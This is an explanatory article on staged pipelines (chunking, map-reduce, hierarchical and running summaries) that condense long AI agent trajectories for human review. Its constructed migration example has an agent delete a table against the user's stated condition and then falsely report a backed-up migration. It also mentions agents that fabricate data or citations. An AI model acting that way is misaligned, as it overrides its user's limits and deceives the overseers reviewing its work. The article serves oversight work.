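# Chunked, hierarchical and extract-then-summarize pipelines for very long agent trajectories

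## Why long agent runs are condensed in stages

A condensing pipeline turns the full record of an AI agent's work, such as writing software, running an experiment or moving a company's data into a new system, into a report that a person can read. Someone can then judge how the work went, either afterwards or while the agent is still working. The record can run to millions of tokens, the units in which language models read and write. Hardly anyone will read that much, and often a language model can't process it all at once. The pipelines therefore work in stages. A first pass shortens or sorts pieces of the record, and later passes work on its output. Each pass leaves something out, and the value of the final report depends largely on what was left out.

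### Agents, steps and tokens

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026), which describes a UK AI Security Institute tool for reviewing long runs, defines an AI agent as a model that has access to tools in some environment and can act with them. The model writes a message, usually with a tool call such as a shell command or a database query. The software around the model runs the call and returns the output, which the model reads before it writes again. A step is one numbered round of this process, consisting of an agent output and the tool result it led to. The trajectory is the full ordered record of the run, including the instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results. Papers also use "transcript", "trace" and "log" for much the same thing. An agent can delegate parts of the job to further agents it starts, called sub-agents, and the record includes their work too.

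A token is a short piece of text, roughly four characters or three-quarters of a word by the rule of thumb in Dartmouth's *AI Tokens General Guide*. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives a slightly lower figure of 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's model family. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or about 400 tokens a page. That conversion suits prose, but agent logs use more tokens for the same amount of text because they are full of brackets, escape characters and file paths. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) measured only 1.73 characters per token in raw logs, so a log takes about twice as many tokens as English text of the same length.

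### How long the records are

The run that Pilditch and colleagues examine generated almost 13 million tokens. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn a machine-learning research brief into a finished paper. It made 554 tool calls of its own and launched sub-agents 79 times. The sub-agents' work accounts for 89% of the tokens, and the main agent's accounts for the other 11%, or about 1.4 million. At 400 tokens a page, the whole run would fill about 32,500 pages, and a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need about half a working year.

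The agent went through compaction eight times during that run. Compaction replaces the agent's earlier context with a shorter version so that the agent can keep working. A reviewer's report also condenses the run, but for a reader who did not see it and may have reason to doubt the agent's own account.

Ordinary office work can produce records of similar size. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, two researchers at Salesforce, looked at twelve of their own working sessions with an agent. The median session took up about 11 megabytes, or 6 million tokens. They chose the sessions by size, so the figure describes long sessions rather than typical ones, but long sessions are the ones that need condensing.

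Agent runs have also been getting longer. When the research organisation Transluce introduced Docent, an earlier tool for analysing agent transcripts, it described the problem as single transcripts running to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Several current models could read such a transcript in one call. Pilditch and colleagues now describe agents that work for days or weeks, delegate to hundreds of sub-agents and generate billions of tokens.

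### Why one call is not enough

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including its answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models have windows of 1 million tokens, and its older models have windows of 200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input. Claude's API returns an error if the input is longer than the window, and the median session in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's set is about six times too long.

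Keeping only the end of a long record makes it fit in the context window but loses information from earlier in the session. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this approach as a baseline for their live trace model, a system that keeps a structured record of a run as it proceeds. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 the last 100,000 characters of each session and asked up to six plain questions about the run, including what the user had last asked for, how many turns there had been and which files the agent had touched. The average score was 0.48 out of 1. The model scored 0.83 on the user's latest request, which tends to be near the end, but only 0.13 on the files, because that list builds up over the whole session and most of the session was missing. The window allows far more than 100,000 characters, and a longer tail would surely have done better, but a tail that fits into 1 million tokens still leaves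 out the first 5 million tokens of a 6-million-token session.

Context windows may grow enough to fit some of the trajectories that are too long today, but models may still read them poorly. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens in the window rises, an effect called context rot. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a measurement from LOCA-bench, a benchmark in which the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96.0% to 14.7% as the descriptions of the agent's environment grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The size of the drop may not carry over to report writing with current models, because that model is several versions old and the benchmark tested agents at work. But the decline is consistent with Anthropic's warning about its current models, and it gives designers a reason to keep each call well below the window's limit.

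Long runs are also hard for people to review. Pilditch and colleagues write that the work takes scarce subject expertise and the ability to connect events far apart in the transcript. Reviewers don't get more time when there are more tokens to read or when companies release models faster. A pipeline therefore has to save reading time and also preserve the connections between distant events, which is harder.

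### What a reviewer wants from a report

A reader of a report on an agent run wants to know what the agent did, in what order, what went wrong, and which steps to open to check. A score shows very little of this. AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* calls average pass rates useful but warns that they can hide important nuances. The institute's later guide, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, recommends using transcripts to find out why an agent fails and not just how often. The agent's final product can also mislead. Pilditch and colleagues point out that a finished research paper may conceal fabricated data or invented citations. An ICML keynote abstract, *From Scores to Process Evidence* (2026), adds that final outcomes can also miss shortcuts and effects of the harness, the software in which the model runs. While a run is still going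 on, Pakhomov and Nijkamp's observer needs to know what the agent is doing now, what it has settled and what is still pending.

Order belongs on the list because it can determine whether actions do harm. For example, deleting a table is routine after a verified backup but can be disastrous before one. The reviewer needs to know where to look because a model will usually have written the report, and models make mistakes when they read trajectories. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge produces more text to interpret, can overstate its confidence, and can make errors that are hard to verify. The report's claims are hard to check without source links, which connect each statement to the original step that supports it and let the reviewer settle a doubt in a minute or so.

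### Four pipelines

The designs differ in what the first stage does to the record.

- **Map-reduce** cuts the trajectory into chunks, runs of consecutive steps small enough for one call, processes every chunk separately with the same prompt and combines the results in one round; *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) applies a variant with a sliding memory to agent trajectories that exceed the context window.
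- **Hierarchical merging** summarizes the chunks, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remains, while its close relative, the running summary, is a single text that the model rewrites as it reads each new chunk in order.
- **Structured extraction** fills a fixed set of fields for each step, so that later stages work from a table of records, and *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) follows a related plan in which a parser first pulls the action steps out of the log and a model then condenses them into four fields: the goal, the context explored, the edits and the overall path.
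- **Rule-based flagging** marks steps with fixed, repeatable tests, such as patterns, exit codes or thresholds, before a model writes anything, much as *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules to shorten a trajectory to a set number of characters, keeping the order of steps and the evidence of failure, before a model judges it.

Designers can combine these approaches. For instance, they can use rules to pick the steps that a model then summarizes, and a table of extracted records can be long enough to need merging.

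### A constructed example: the database migration

The following case is constructed. No real agent produced it, and its numbers are round so that the arithmetic stays easy.

Suppose an agent has to migrate a database, which includes moving data from an old table into a new one. The run takes 900 steps of about 2,000 tokens each, or 1.8 million tokens in all (about 4,500 pages). This is too long for any of the context windows above, so the pipeline cuts the trajectory into 12 chunks of 75 steps. Each chunk has about 150,000 tokens and would fit even in a 200,000-token window. Two chunks of 900,000 tokens would just fit in the largest windows, but context rot would be worse. The reviewer wants a report of about two pages, so the pipeline must remove well over 99.9% of the text.

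Four steps matter:

| Step | Chunk | What happens | How it looks within its chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2 (steps 76–150) | The user tells the agent to keep the old table until someone has checked the backup. | An ordinary instruction, which the agent has done nothing to violate |
| 395 | 6 (steps 376–450) | The backup command reports success but writes an empty file. | A routine command that worked |
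| 640 | 9 (steps 601–675) | The agent deletes the old table. | The usual clean-up after a migration |
| 870 | 12 (steps 826–900) | The agent reports a complete, backed-up migration. | A satisfactory end to the job |

A careful reader of chunk 6 might notice that the tool result at step 395 lists the backup file at zero bytes, but this is one line in 150,000 tokens, directly under a success message. The old table is also still in place and 505 steps remain, so an empty file is at worst a defect the agent can fix by rerunning the command. A summarizer with a few hundred words for the whole chunk could reasonably write that the agent backed up the database. The deletion at step 640 looks even more harmless, because migrations often end with the removal of the old table and nothing in chunk 9 shows that the user had attached a condition to it.

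The steps look different when read together. The user set a condition, nobody met it, and the agent deleted the table anyway, then reported a backup that does not exist. If the new table turns out to be faulty, there is no old one to return to. The evidence also includes the fact that no step between 395 and 640 checks the backup. That gap spans chunks 6 to 9, and a model that sees only chunk 7 has no reason to look for a check.

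Larger chunks would not solve the reviewer's problem at present window sizes. The trajectory from step 110 to step 640 is about 1.06 million tokens long, slightly more than the whole window of GPT-6 Astra and well above its input limit. None of the models above can read the instruction, the deletion and everything in between in a single call. A model can compare the instruction and the deletion only at a later stage, and only if the first stage kept both.

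## Summarizing chunks in parallel and combining the results

A map-reduce pipeline processes each chunk of the trajectory in a separate model call, so no call reads the whole trajectory. The calls don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once, and twelve chunks take roughly as long as one. A reducer, either a simple rule or one more model call, then combines the answers. The drawback is that the call for chunk 9 of the database migration has no information from chunk 2.

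### The arithmetic

Summarizing a trajectory of L tokens in chunks of C tokens takes N = L/C calls, rounded up. If each call returns a summary of s tokens, the reducer has to read N × s tokens. One round of combining works only if those tokens fit in the reducer's context window, with room left for the prompt and the answer. The table assumes chunks of 150,000 tokens and summaries of 500 tokens, a little over a page each.

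| Trajectory | Calls (N) | Tokens to combine (N × s) | One round enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The migration, 1.8 million tokens | 12 | 6,000 | Yes |
| The AI research run described earlier, 13 million | 87 | 43,500 | Yes |
| A run of 1 billion tokens | 6,667 | 3.3 million | No, not even in a window of 1 million |

With these settings, a reducer with a 200,000-token window can handle trajectories of up to about 60 million tokens. Beyond that, the pipeline has to merge summaries repeatedly, as the next section describes.

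The first stage shrinks the migration from 1.8 million tokens to 6,000, a factor of 300, and the reducer then cuts these to a two-page report of about 800. So almost all the selection happens in calls that each receive a twelfth of the run or less. Longer chunk summaries would leave more of the selection to the reducer. Twelve summaries of 5,000 tokens total 60,000, which still fits easily in its context window.

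No formula gives the right chunk size. In a talk written up in hamel.dev's *How to Process Documents at Scale with LLMs* (2025), the Berkeley researcher Shreya Shankar explains that small chunks lose context, while the model misses details in the middle of large ones. Her open-source system, presented in *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024), builds and tunes pipelines for long documents. It tests chunk sizes from 15% to 75% of the model's context limit, along with others based on the average document length, and compares the results on a sample.

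### Where to cut

The simplest way to split a transcript is by token count. Inspect Scout, an open-source library for scanning agent transcripts, does this when a transcript is too long for the scanning model. Each segment can fill up to 80% of the model's available context, according to the library's documentation (Meridian Labs, *Multi Agent*). The changelog (Meridian Labs, 2026) lists the feature under version 0.4.20, released on 16 March 2026.

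If the whole window is available, a 200,000-token model gets segments of 160,000 tokens, or 80 steps of the migration, and the run again needs 12 calls. With a 1-million-token window, the run needs only three calls, covering steps 1–400, 401–800 and 801–900. The user's instruction at step 110 and the empty backup at step 395 then happen to fall in the same segment, and the deletion at step 640 is in the next one.

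A pipeline can cut a transcript where one agent's work ends and another's begins, rather than after a fixed number of tokens, which can fall in the middle of a task. Scout can arrange a transcript as a tree of "spans", with one span for the main agent and one for each sub-agent. It scans each span separately and cuts up only those that are too long. These boundaries are natural because each sub-agent has its own task and its own ending. But Scout's reducers combine results only within a span, not across spans, so the research run, with its 79 sub-agent launches, could return up to 80 separate answers. Restricting the scan to the main agent would avoid this but skip most of that run. Scout also skips single-turn helpers, such as a model that checks shell commands before they run. That is usually sensible, but not for a reviewer who wants to know whether the checker approved a dangerous command.

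A trajectory can also be split at compaction boundaries. By default, Scout merges the messages on both sides of each boundary so that the scan covers the full conversation. A developer can limit the scan to the stretch after the last compaction, but in a run with eight compactions, that covers only the last of nine stretches. The lower-level functions in Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* can also return a separate list of messages for each stretch. Each of these chunks corresponds roughly to what the agent had in its own context, so a reviewer can judge a decision by what the agent could still read when it made it. However, the stretches can be long. In Inspect, the evaluation framework from UK AISI, the default threshold for one form of compaction is 90% of the context window. An agent with a 1-million-token window could therefore leave stretches of 900,000 tokens, which Scout would have to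 split again for a scanning model with the same window.

The last option is to cut where the activity changes. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions separating planning, execution and reporting. A person has to find those transitions first, or a model has to do it in an extra pass. Cutting by activity would still put the migration's backup and clean-up in different chunks, because they are different activities.

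### Overlapping chunks

Any cut can separate things that belong together, such as a tool call and its result. The usual fix is to overlap the chunks. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), a study of question answering on legal documents, inserts an extra chunk between adjacent chunks A and B, made of the second half of A and the first half of B. For the migration, this would take 23 calls instead of 12, and any two steps up to 37 apart would share at least one chunk.

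That overlap is enough to put a command in the same chunk as its error message, or an error in the same chunk as its immediate fix. It is too short to do the same for the instruction and the deletion, which are 530 steps apart. Overlap also creates duplicates. If a failed command falls in two chunks, it appears in both summaries, and a reducer that adds up failures counts it twice.

*A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (2026) advises against any overlap between chunks. Its evidence comes from retrieval, where a search picks a few short passages for a model to answer from, so the advice may not apply to a map-reduce pipeline, which reads every chunk. For agent trajectories, a precaution that takes less compute than overlap is to cut only between steps, which keeps every tool call with its result.

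### The prompt for each chunk

Scout's default prompt, printed in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, contains the numbered messages, a question, and instructions to format the answer a certain way and explain it, citing message numbers. The numbering continues from one segment to the next, and Scout converts each citation into a link to the original message. Reviewers can therefore check the source even when the answer comes from the middle of a segmented transcript.

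Two of Scout's defaults can cause trouble. Scout leaves out system messages, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. If the rule against deleting unverified data is in the system message, a model scanning for broken rules won't see it. The template also introduces the text simply as a transcript, without mentioning that it may be one of several segments. A model given only steps 1–400 and asked whether the agent finished the job will reasonably answer no. Developers can change both settings, and Shankar and colleagues suggest telling the model that it has only part of the document.

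What the prompt should ask for also depends on the reducer. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer optimizer for DocETL. In its example from public defenders' case files, a first stage that extracts short snippets may look more accurate when tested alone, but one that keeps more of the surrounding text can give a better final result, because the reducer can use that text to remove duplicates and false positives. The optimizer therefore scores complete pipelines instead of tuning each stage separately. For agent reports, this is a reason to have each call return the relevant circumstances along with its verdict.

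### What the reducers discard

Scout's default reducer depends on the type of answer. The table below applies the defaults to invented answers for the three segments of the migration.

| Question and answer type | Steps 1–400 | Steps 401–800 | Steps 801–900 | Default reducer and result | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a command leave an empty file? (yes/no) | Yes | No | No | Any: yes | How often it happened and whether the agent fixed it |
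| How many tool calls failed? (number) | 12 | 3 | 0 | Mean: 5 | The total, which is 15 |
| How careful was the agent? (one label) | Careful | Careless | Careful | Majority: careful | The verdict on the segment with the deletion |
| Which problems occurred? (several labels) | Tool error, empty file | Tool error | None | Union: tool error, empty file | That tool errors occurred in two segments |
| What state are the backup and the old table in? (structured) | 0 bytes; in place | Unknown; deleted | Complete; unknown | Last: complete; unknown | The empty file and the deletion |
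| What did the agent do? (free text) | A summary | A summary | A summary | Model call: one combined summary | Whatever the model leaves out |

The "any" rule suits a search for rare events, since one positive segment is enough. It also passes on every false alarm, and false alarms become more likely as the number of segments grows. The mean gives the final 100 steps as much weight as the first 400. It is also a poor choice for counts. Scout has built-in reducers for the median, maximum and minimum but not for a sum, so a developer who wants a total has to write a short function.

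Majority voting is risky for safety reviews because serious mistakes usually take up a small part of a run. For example, if the model judges a deletion in one segment to be careless but finds no problem in two uneventful segments, the majority result is that there was no problem. Ties are broken by using the answer from the latest of the tied segments.

The structured case is the worst of the six. Scout returns the last segment's record and merges in auxiliary fields from the others. This works for questions about the final state if the last segment contains the evidence. Here the last segment contains only the agent's claim that the backup is complete, and the default reducer returns that claim as the result for the whole run.

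Dubois and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they built a scanner for refusals in cybersecurity tasks. They considered chunking the transcripts but decided against it, because a model can refuse at first and comply later, which their scheme labels "partial refusal". Suppose one segment contains only a refusal and the next two contain only normal work. A majority vote returns "no refusal", and a rule that picks the most severe label returns "critical refusal". The correct label, "partial refusal", isn't among the segment labels, so no rule that picks one of them can return it.

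Rules like these are still better than returning the first chunk's answer when chunks disagree. *ChunkRank* (2026) reports that most applications do this and finds it worse than the alternatives. The answer to a yes/no question about the migration's deletion would then depend entirely on the opening steps.

A model call can do more than a fixed rule. Scout's version gives the model each segment's answer and explanation, and a developer can add instructions, such as merging duplicate findings and ranking them by severity. If the first summary mentions the user's condition and the empty file, and the second mentions the deletion, the model can connect them. It can also detect contradictions. *SPD-RAG* (2026) credits an earlier system, LLM×MapReduce, with separating two problems: one chunk may need information from another, and two chunks may contradict each other. In LLM×MapReduce, each call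 returns its findings in a fixed structure with a calibrated confidence, which gives the reducer some basis for choosing between conflicting answers.

The reducer receives only what the first stage returned. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested chunked map-reduce on 817 questions about 115 documents of at least 100 pages, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read as page images. Map-reduce scored 0.193 and a single request 0.204, so chunking made practically no difference, even though the single request had to use shrunken, stitched-together pages. On documents under 100 pages, the single request scored 0.444. The study attributes most of the remaining loss to connections between chunks and to evidence that no chunk's answer mentioned. Results may be better with text logs and newer models, but this test suggests that a pipeline can process every page of a long record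 without understanding it.

### Adding context to each chunk

DocETL tries to solve the problem before the reducer runs. Its "gather" operation attaches material from other parts of the document to each chunk before the model reads it. DocETL's *Gather Operation* lists the options: neighbouring chunks in full, summaries of chunks further away, the first chunk of the document, and the headings that apply to the current passage. Labels separate this context from the chunk, and a note marks any skipped text. The documentation recommends using later chunks sparingly, since earlier ones usually provide enough context.

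In the migration, gather could attach the summaries of chunks 1 to 8 to chunk 9. This helps only if the summary of chunk 2 includes the user's condition, so that the model reads it alongside the deletion and can consider whether anyone checked the backup. Attaching the first chunk in full wouldn't help, because it ends at step 75 and the instruction comes at step 110. The prompt for the chunk summaries should therefore include an explicit request for user instructions that still apply.

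The number of tokens the pipeline reads depends on the context attached to each chunk. With summaries alone, it reads the trajectory twice, once to summarize the chunks and once to analyse them. Including about 33,000 tokens of attached summaries, the total is 3.6 million tokens instead of 1.8 million, and the calls within each pass can still run in parallel. Attaching the two previous chunks in full as well raises the total to about 6.8 million tokens and makes most calls around 450,000 tokens long, too long for models with 200,000-token windows.

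Evidence that gather improves results is limited. Shankar and colleagues used it to summarize each officer's misconduct in 227 documents from California police departments. The plan with gather gave each chunk the full text of the previous two chunks and summaries of the earlier text. The most similar plan without chunking already extracted the same kinds of information.

| Share of outputs that pass | Without chunking | With chunking and gather |
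|---|---|---|
| The officer has a specific name | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| The summary has a date and location | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| The summary describes each instance extensively | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Cost of the run | $0.55 | $1.35 |

These differences are small, and the gains can't be attributed to gather alone because the second plan also added chunking, extracted headings and metadata, and a round in which a model checked and refined its output. The documents averaged 12,500 tokens and the chunks were 12,840 tokens, so many documents probably fit in one chunk, which had no neighbouring chunks to gather.

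In another test, on video game reviews, DocETL's optimizer chose chunks of about 105,000 tokens and no gather step, which makes sense because one customer's review rarely depends on another's. The chunked plan cut the share of invented review IDs to 31.2%, from 46.5% with a single call on a shortened document, though it too included a checking round. Adding context can even reduce accuracy. In a question-answering test on particle accelerator manuals, *Application Of Large Language Models For The Extraction Of Information* (2025) found that including the paragraphs before and after each retrieved one lowered it slightly.

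An agent's steps depend on what came before far more than reviews or manual paragraphs do, so gather should be more useful for trajectories, though none of these tests measured that.

### Reading whole transcripts, then grouping the findings

Docent, Transluce's transcript analysis tool, applies the same two stages to whole transcripts instead of chunks. In the documentation's example, 100 calls each process one transcript, and one more call looks for patterns across all 100 results. For instance, the first 100 calls might check whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and if so, why. The last call would then sort the failures by cause.

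Because Docent doesn't cut the transcripts in this workflow, an instruction and its violation reach the model together, provided the transcript fits in the context window. The migration transcript doesn't. For a run like the AI research project, a developer could treat each sub-agent's conversation as a transcript, which gives about 80 readings and one grouping call. This would reveal problems shared by many sub-agents, such as a broken tool, but would be less useful for following a single decision from the main agent to a sub-agent and back.

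Grouping also loses different information than summarizing does. A reviewer learns which kinds of failure occurred and how common they were, but not necessarily the order of events. Docent can use the groups for a second reading, in which the model has to choose among the categories from the first round. If the model rereads the original transcripts, it can find cases it missed in the first round, when the question was vaguer.

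## Summaries of summaries and running summaries

A billion-token run produces 6,667 chunk summaries, too many to combine in one round. Hierarchical merging combines them in groups, level by level, while a running summary avoids the need for separate chunk summaries. Researchers have compared the two methods mainly on books, which, like trajectories, are long and ordered, but are far easier for a layperson to judge.

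### Merging level by level

Summarizing summaries goes back to Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They wanted people to supervise a model on a task that takes too long to check, which is much the same problem as reviewing a trajectory. Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel, but once they had split the task, a person could judge one piece after reading a single passage or a few short summaries. Collecting the same data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

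The model belonged to the GPT-3 family and had a context window of only 2,048 tokens. It summarized short passages, then merged those summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, in a tree up to three levels deep for books of hundreds of thousands of words. A passage from the middle of a book is hard to follow on its own, so each call also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of the books, but they often left out important details. The summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions a woman called Laura who has breast cancer but never explains who she is or why she matters, because that context was lost as the summaries were merged.

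Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, dropped the training and turned the method into a few prompts for an off-the-shelf model. For a document of L tokens, a context window of W tokens and chunks of C tokens, it works like this:

1. Cut the document into L/C chunks, rounded up, that don't overlap and that end at sentence boundaries. Summarize each one separately. These are the level-0 summaries.
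2. Merge as many consecutive level-0 summaries as will fit in one call. The prompt, the summaries and any added context must together stay below W − G₁ tokens, where G₁ leaves room for the new summary. Do the same with the next batch of level-0 summaries, but now add the merged summaries that already exist at level 1, so that the model knows what came before.
3. Treat the level-1 summaries the same way, with their own length limit G₂, and carry on until one summary remains.

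If a summary is too long, the pipeline generates another, up to a fixed number of times. A final prompt removes phrases such as "in this section", which make no sense once the sections are gone.

If each merge combines four summaries, the migration's 12 chunks form three groups: chunks 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. The user's condition is in the first group, the empty backup in the second and the deletion in the third. Without added context, the model can have all three facts in its input only at the final merge, and only if each fact is still there after two rounds of summarizing. This can happen one merge earlier if the model also gets the summaries of the first two groups when it combines the summaries of chunks 9–12.

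LangChain, a widely used open-source library for building applications on language models, offers both methods but calls hierarchical merging "map-reduce" and the running summary "refine".

### Rewriting one summary

A chunk summary in a tree starts from nothing, and Chang and colleagues suspected that this would produce incoherent results, especially in stories that jump around in time. They therefore also tested a running summary, which they call incremental updating:

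1. Summarize the first chunk.
2. Give the model this summary together with the next chunk, and ask it to update the summary with whatever is important in the new chunk.
3. Repeat for every remaining chunk. Whenever the summary exceeds its maximum length, use a separate prompt to compress it before going on.

The compression prompt proved necessary because the models kept adding material and rarely removed any, even when the updating prompt set a length.

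In the migration, the running summary has one clear advantage, which is that the model reads the deletion in chunk 9 of the original log alongside a summary of everything before it. If that summary still contains the user's condition, the model can check the exact command against it. Because the condition requires someone to check the backup, it can also give the model a reason to notice in chunk 6 that the file is empty. But to be available at chunk 9, the condition has to stay in the summary through six updates, for chunks 3 to 8, and any compressions in between. The model hasn't read the deletion at that stage, so it could easily cut an instruction that nobody has violated.

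A running summary is about as easy to extend as a tree, but it can be harder to repair. If the agent produces a thirteenth chunk, the running summary takes one more call, while the tree takes one for the chunk and up to one for each level above it. If the summary of chunk 2 is wrong, fixing it in a tree without added context takes three calls: one for the chunk, one for its group and one for the top. A running summary carries the mistake forward, so the pipeline has to repeat every update from chunk 2 onwards, which takes 11 calls.

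### Calls, waiting time and tokens

If each merge combines b summaries, merging the summaries of N chunks takes about log_b(N) levels and about (N − 1)/(b − 1) calls, both rounded up. For N = 12 and b = 4, the logarithm is 1.8, so there are two levels, and 11/3 rounds up to four calls. The table compares this tree with the alternatives for the migration, counting each summary as 500 tokens and leaving out the prompts.

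| Method | Calls | Calls that must wait for one another | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce, one round of combining | 13 | 2 | 1,806,000 |
| Hierarchical merging, no added context | 16 | 3 | 1,807,500 |
| Hierarchical merging, earlier merged summaries added | 16 | 5 | 1,809,000 |
| Running summary | 12, plus up to 11 compressions | 12 to 23 | 1,805,500, plus compressions |

The token counts are practically identical, because reading the trajectory accounts for over 99% of each. The methods differ in waiting time. Suppose a call on a full chunk takes a minute and a merge takes ten seconds. If all 12 chunk calls can run at once, map-reduce takes 70 seconds and the tree with added context takes 100 seconds. The running summary takes at least 12 minutes. For the 13-million-token research run, which has 87 chunks, the running summary takes almost an hour and a half, and for a billion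 tokens it takes more than four and a half days.

Added context also slows the tree, because each merge has to wait for the previous one to finish. Wu and colleagues included earlier summaries at the lowest level too. In the migration, that would make the 12 chunk calls run one after another, and the tree would be slower than a running summary without compressions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, work out the costs of the one-round version and the running summary in general terms. Let T(x, y) be the time for a call that reads x tokens and writes y. With k chunks of m tokens, summaries of s tokens and p calls running at once, parallel summarizing with one merge takes at most

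⌈k/p⌉ × T(m, s) + T(k × s, s),

leaving aside the fixed part of the prompt. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The running summary takes about k × T(m + s, s), and a larger p doesn't help.

Smaller chunks speed up the parallel stage but leave more summaries to merge. If the time for a call grows in proportion to the tokens it reads and writes, the fastest chunk size for a trajectory of n tokens is roughly the larger of √(n × s) and n/p, where s is the length of each summary in tokens and p is the number of calls that can run at once. For the migration with 500-token summaries, the square root is 30,000. The fastest chunk size is therefore about 150,000 tokens for a developer who can run 12 calls at once, and about 30,000 for one who can run 60. Running more than 60 calls at once gives no further speedup. The formula doesn't account for whether 30,000 tokens are enough to understand what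 the agent was doing.

Chen and colleagues also consider how long the chunk summaries should be. If the important information is spread evenly, each of the k summaries can be 1/k of the final length. If it isn't, they consider it safer to make every chunk summary as long as the final one. In trajectories, the important information is clearly spread unevenly. Dividing the length of an 800-token report on the migration among 12 chunks would leave 67 tokens for each, or about 50 words, and a 50-word summary of 75 steps would very likely omit the user's condition.

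The number of summaries per merge matters more as runs get longer. At b = 4, the billion-token run takes seven levels of merging. With 200 summaries, or 100,000 tokens, per merge, it takes two. Facts can be lost at every level. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) try to counter this by adding passages from the source to the merges. Chang and colleagues merge as many summaries as fit, which keeps the tree shallow. For the migration, their rule would merge all 12 summaries at once, the same as map-reduce.

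One reason to still use smaller groups is that people can read the intermediate summaries. A tree with one summary per working day or per sub-agent lets a reviewer start at the top and open only the branch that looks odd. Wu and colleagues list this as an advantage of their method, noting that someone with access to the tree can trace an isolated fact back to the original text.

### How the two methods compared on books

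The main comparison of the two methods is several model generations old. Chang and colleagues collected 100 books published within the previous year, so that models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, and GPT-4's context window was then 8,000 tokens. GPT-4 summarized every book by both methods in chunks of 4,096 tokens. Four annotators read the summaries without the books, marked each passage that confused them and wrote a question about it. They marked 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Annotators who checked their colleagues' marks agreed with about 80% of them.

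Chang and colleagues sorted the problems into eight types. The figures are errors per 100 sentences.

| Error type | Meaning | Running | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without key context | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event appears without key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing or unclear | 2.75 | 1.21 |
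| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail contributes nothing to the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | Grammar is faulty or wording ambiguous | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Merging summarizes each chunk without knowing what came before, yet it did better than updating on everything except contradictions, where the two were about even. Chang and colleagues suggest this is probably because updating is a harder instruction to follow. In a single call, the model has to decide what to take from the chunk, what to drop from the summary and whether to reorganize the rest.

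The omissions in this table don't include events that a summary skipped altogether while still reading smoothly, because the annotators could only ask about things the summary mentioned. The study also didn't measure whether the summaries were true. A report stating that the agent backed up the database, migrated the data and removed the old table would get a perfect score for coherence even if it were false.

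To test more models, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the same errors and calculated the percentage of sentences that had none. Annotators agreed with GPT-4's markings about as often as with one another's.

| Model and chunk size | Merged | Running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2,048 tokens | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2,048 tokens | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 2,048 tokens | 81.5 | 64.5 |
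| Claude 2, 2,048 tokens | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2, 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |

The two Claude 2 rows are the most useful for designing a pipeline today. An average book makes 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens but only three of 88,000. With two updates instead of 92, the running summary scored 12 points higher and caught up with merging, so the damage seems to come largely from the number of rewrites. The migration, with 11 updates, is much closer to the two-update case, and the research run, with 86, is near the 92-update case, although current models should handle each update better than Claude 2 did.

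Even the good case, Claude 2 with large chunks, had a serious gap. Its summary of a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda left out the first generation's entire story and concentrated on the end of the book. A reviewer relying on a similar summary of an agent trajectory could miss everything the user said on the first day.

In 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries, annotators chose the merged summary 54 times and the running one 44 times, with two ties. They favoured the running summary for detail by 83 to 11, and the merged one for structure by 59 to 35. For a reviewer looking for a particular mistake, the extra detail could well be worth some awkward transitions.

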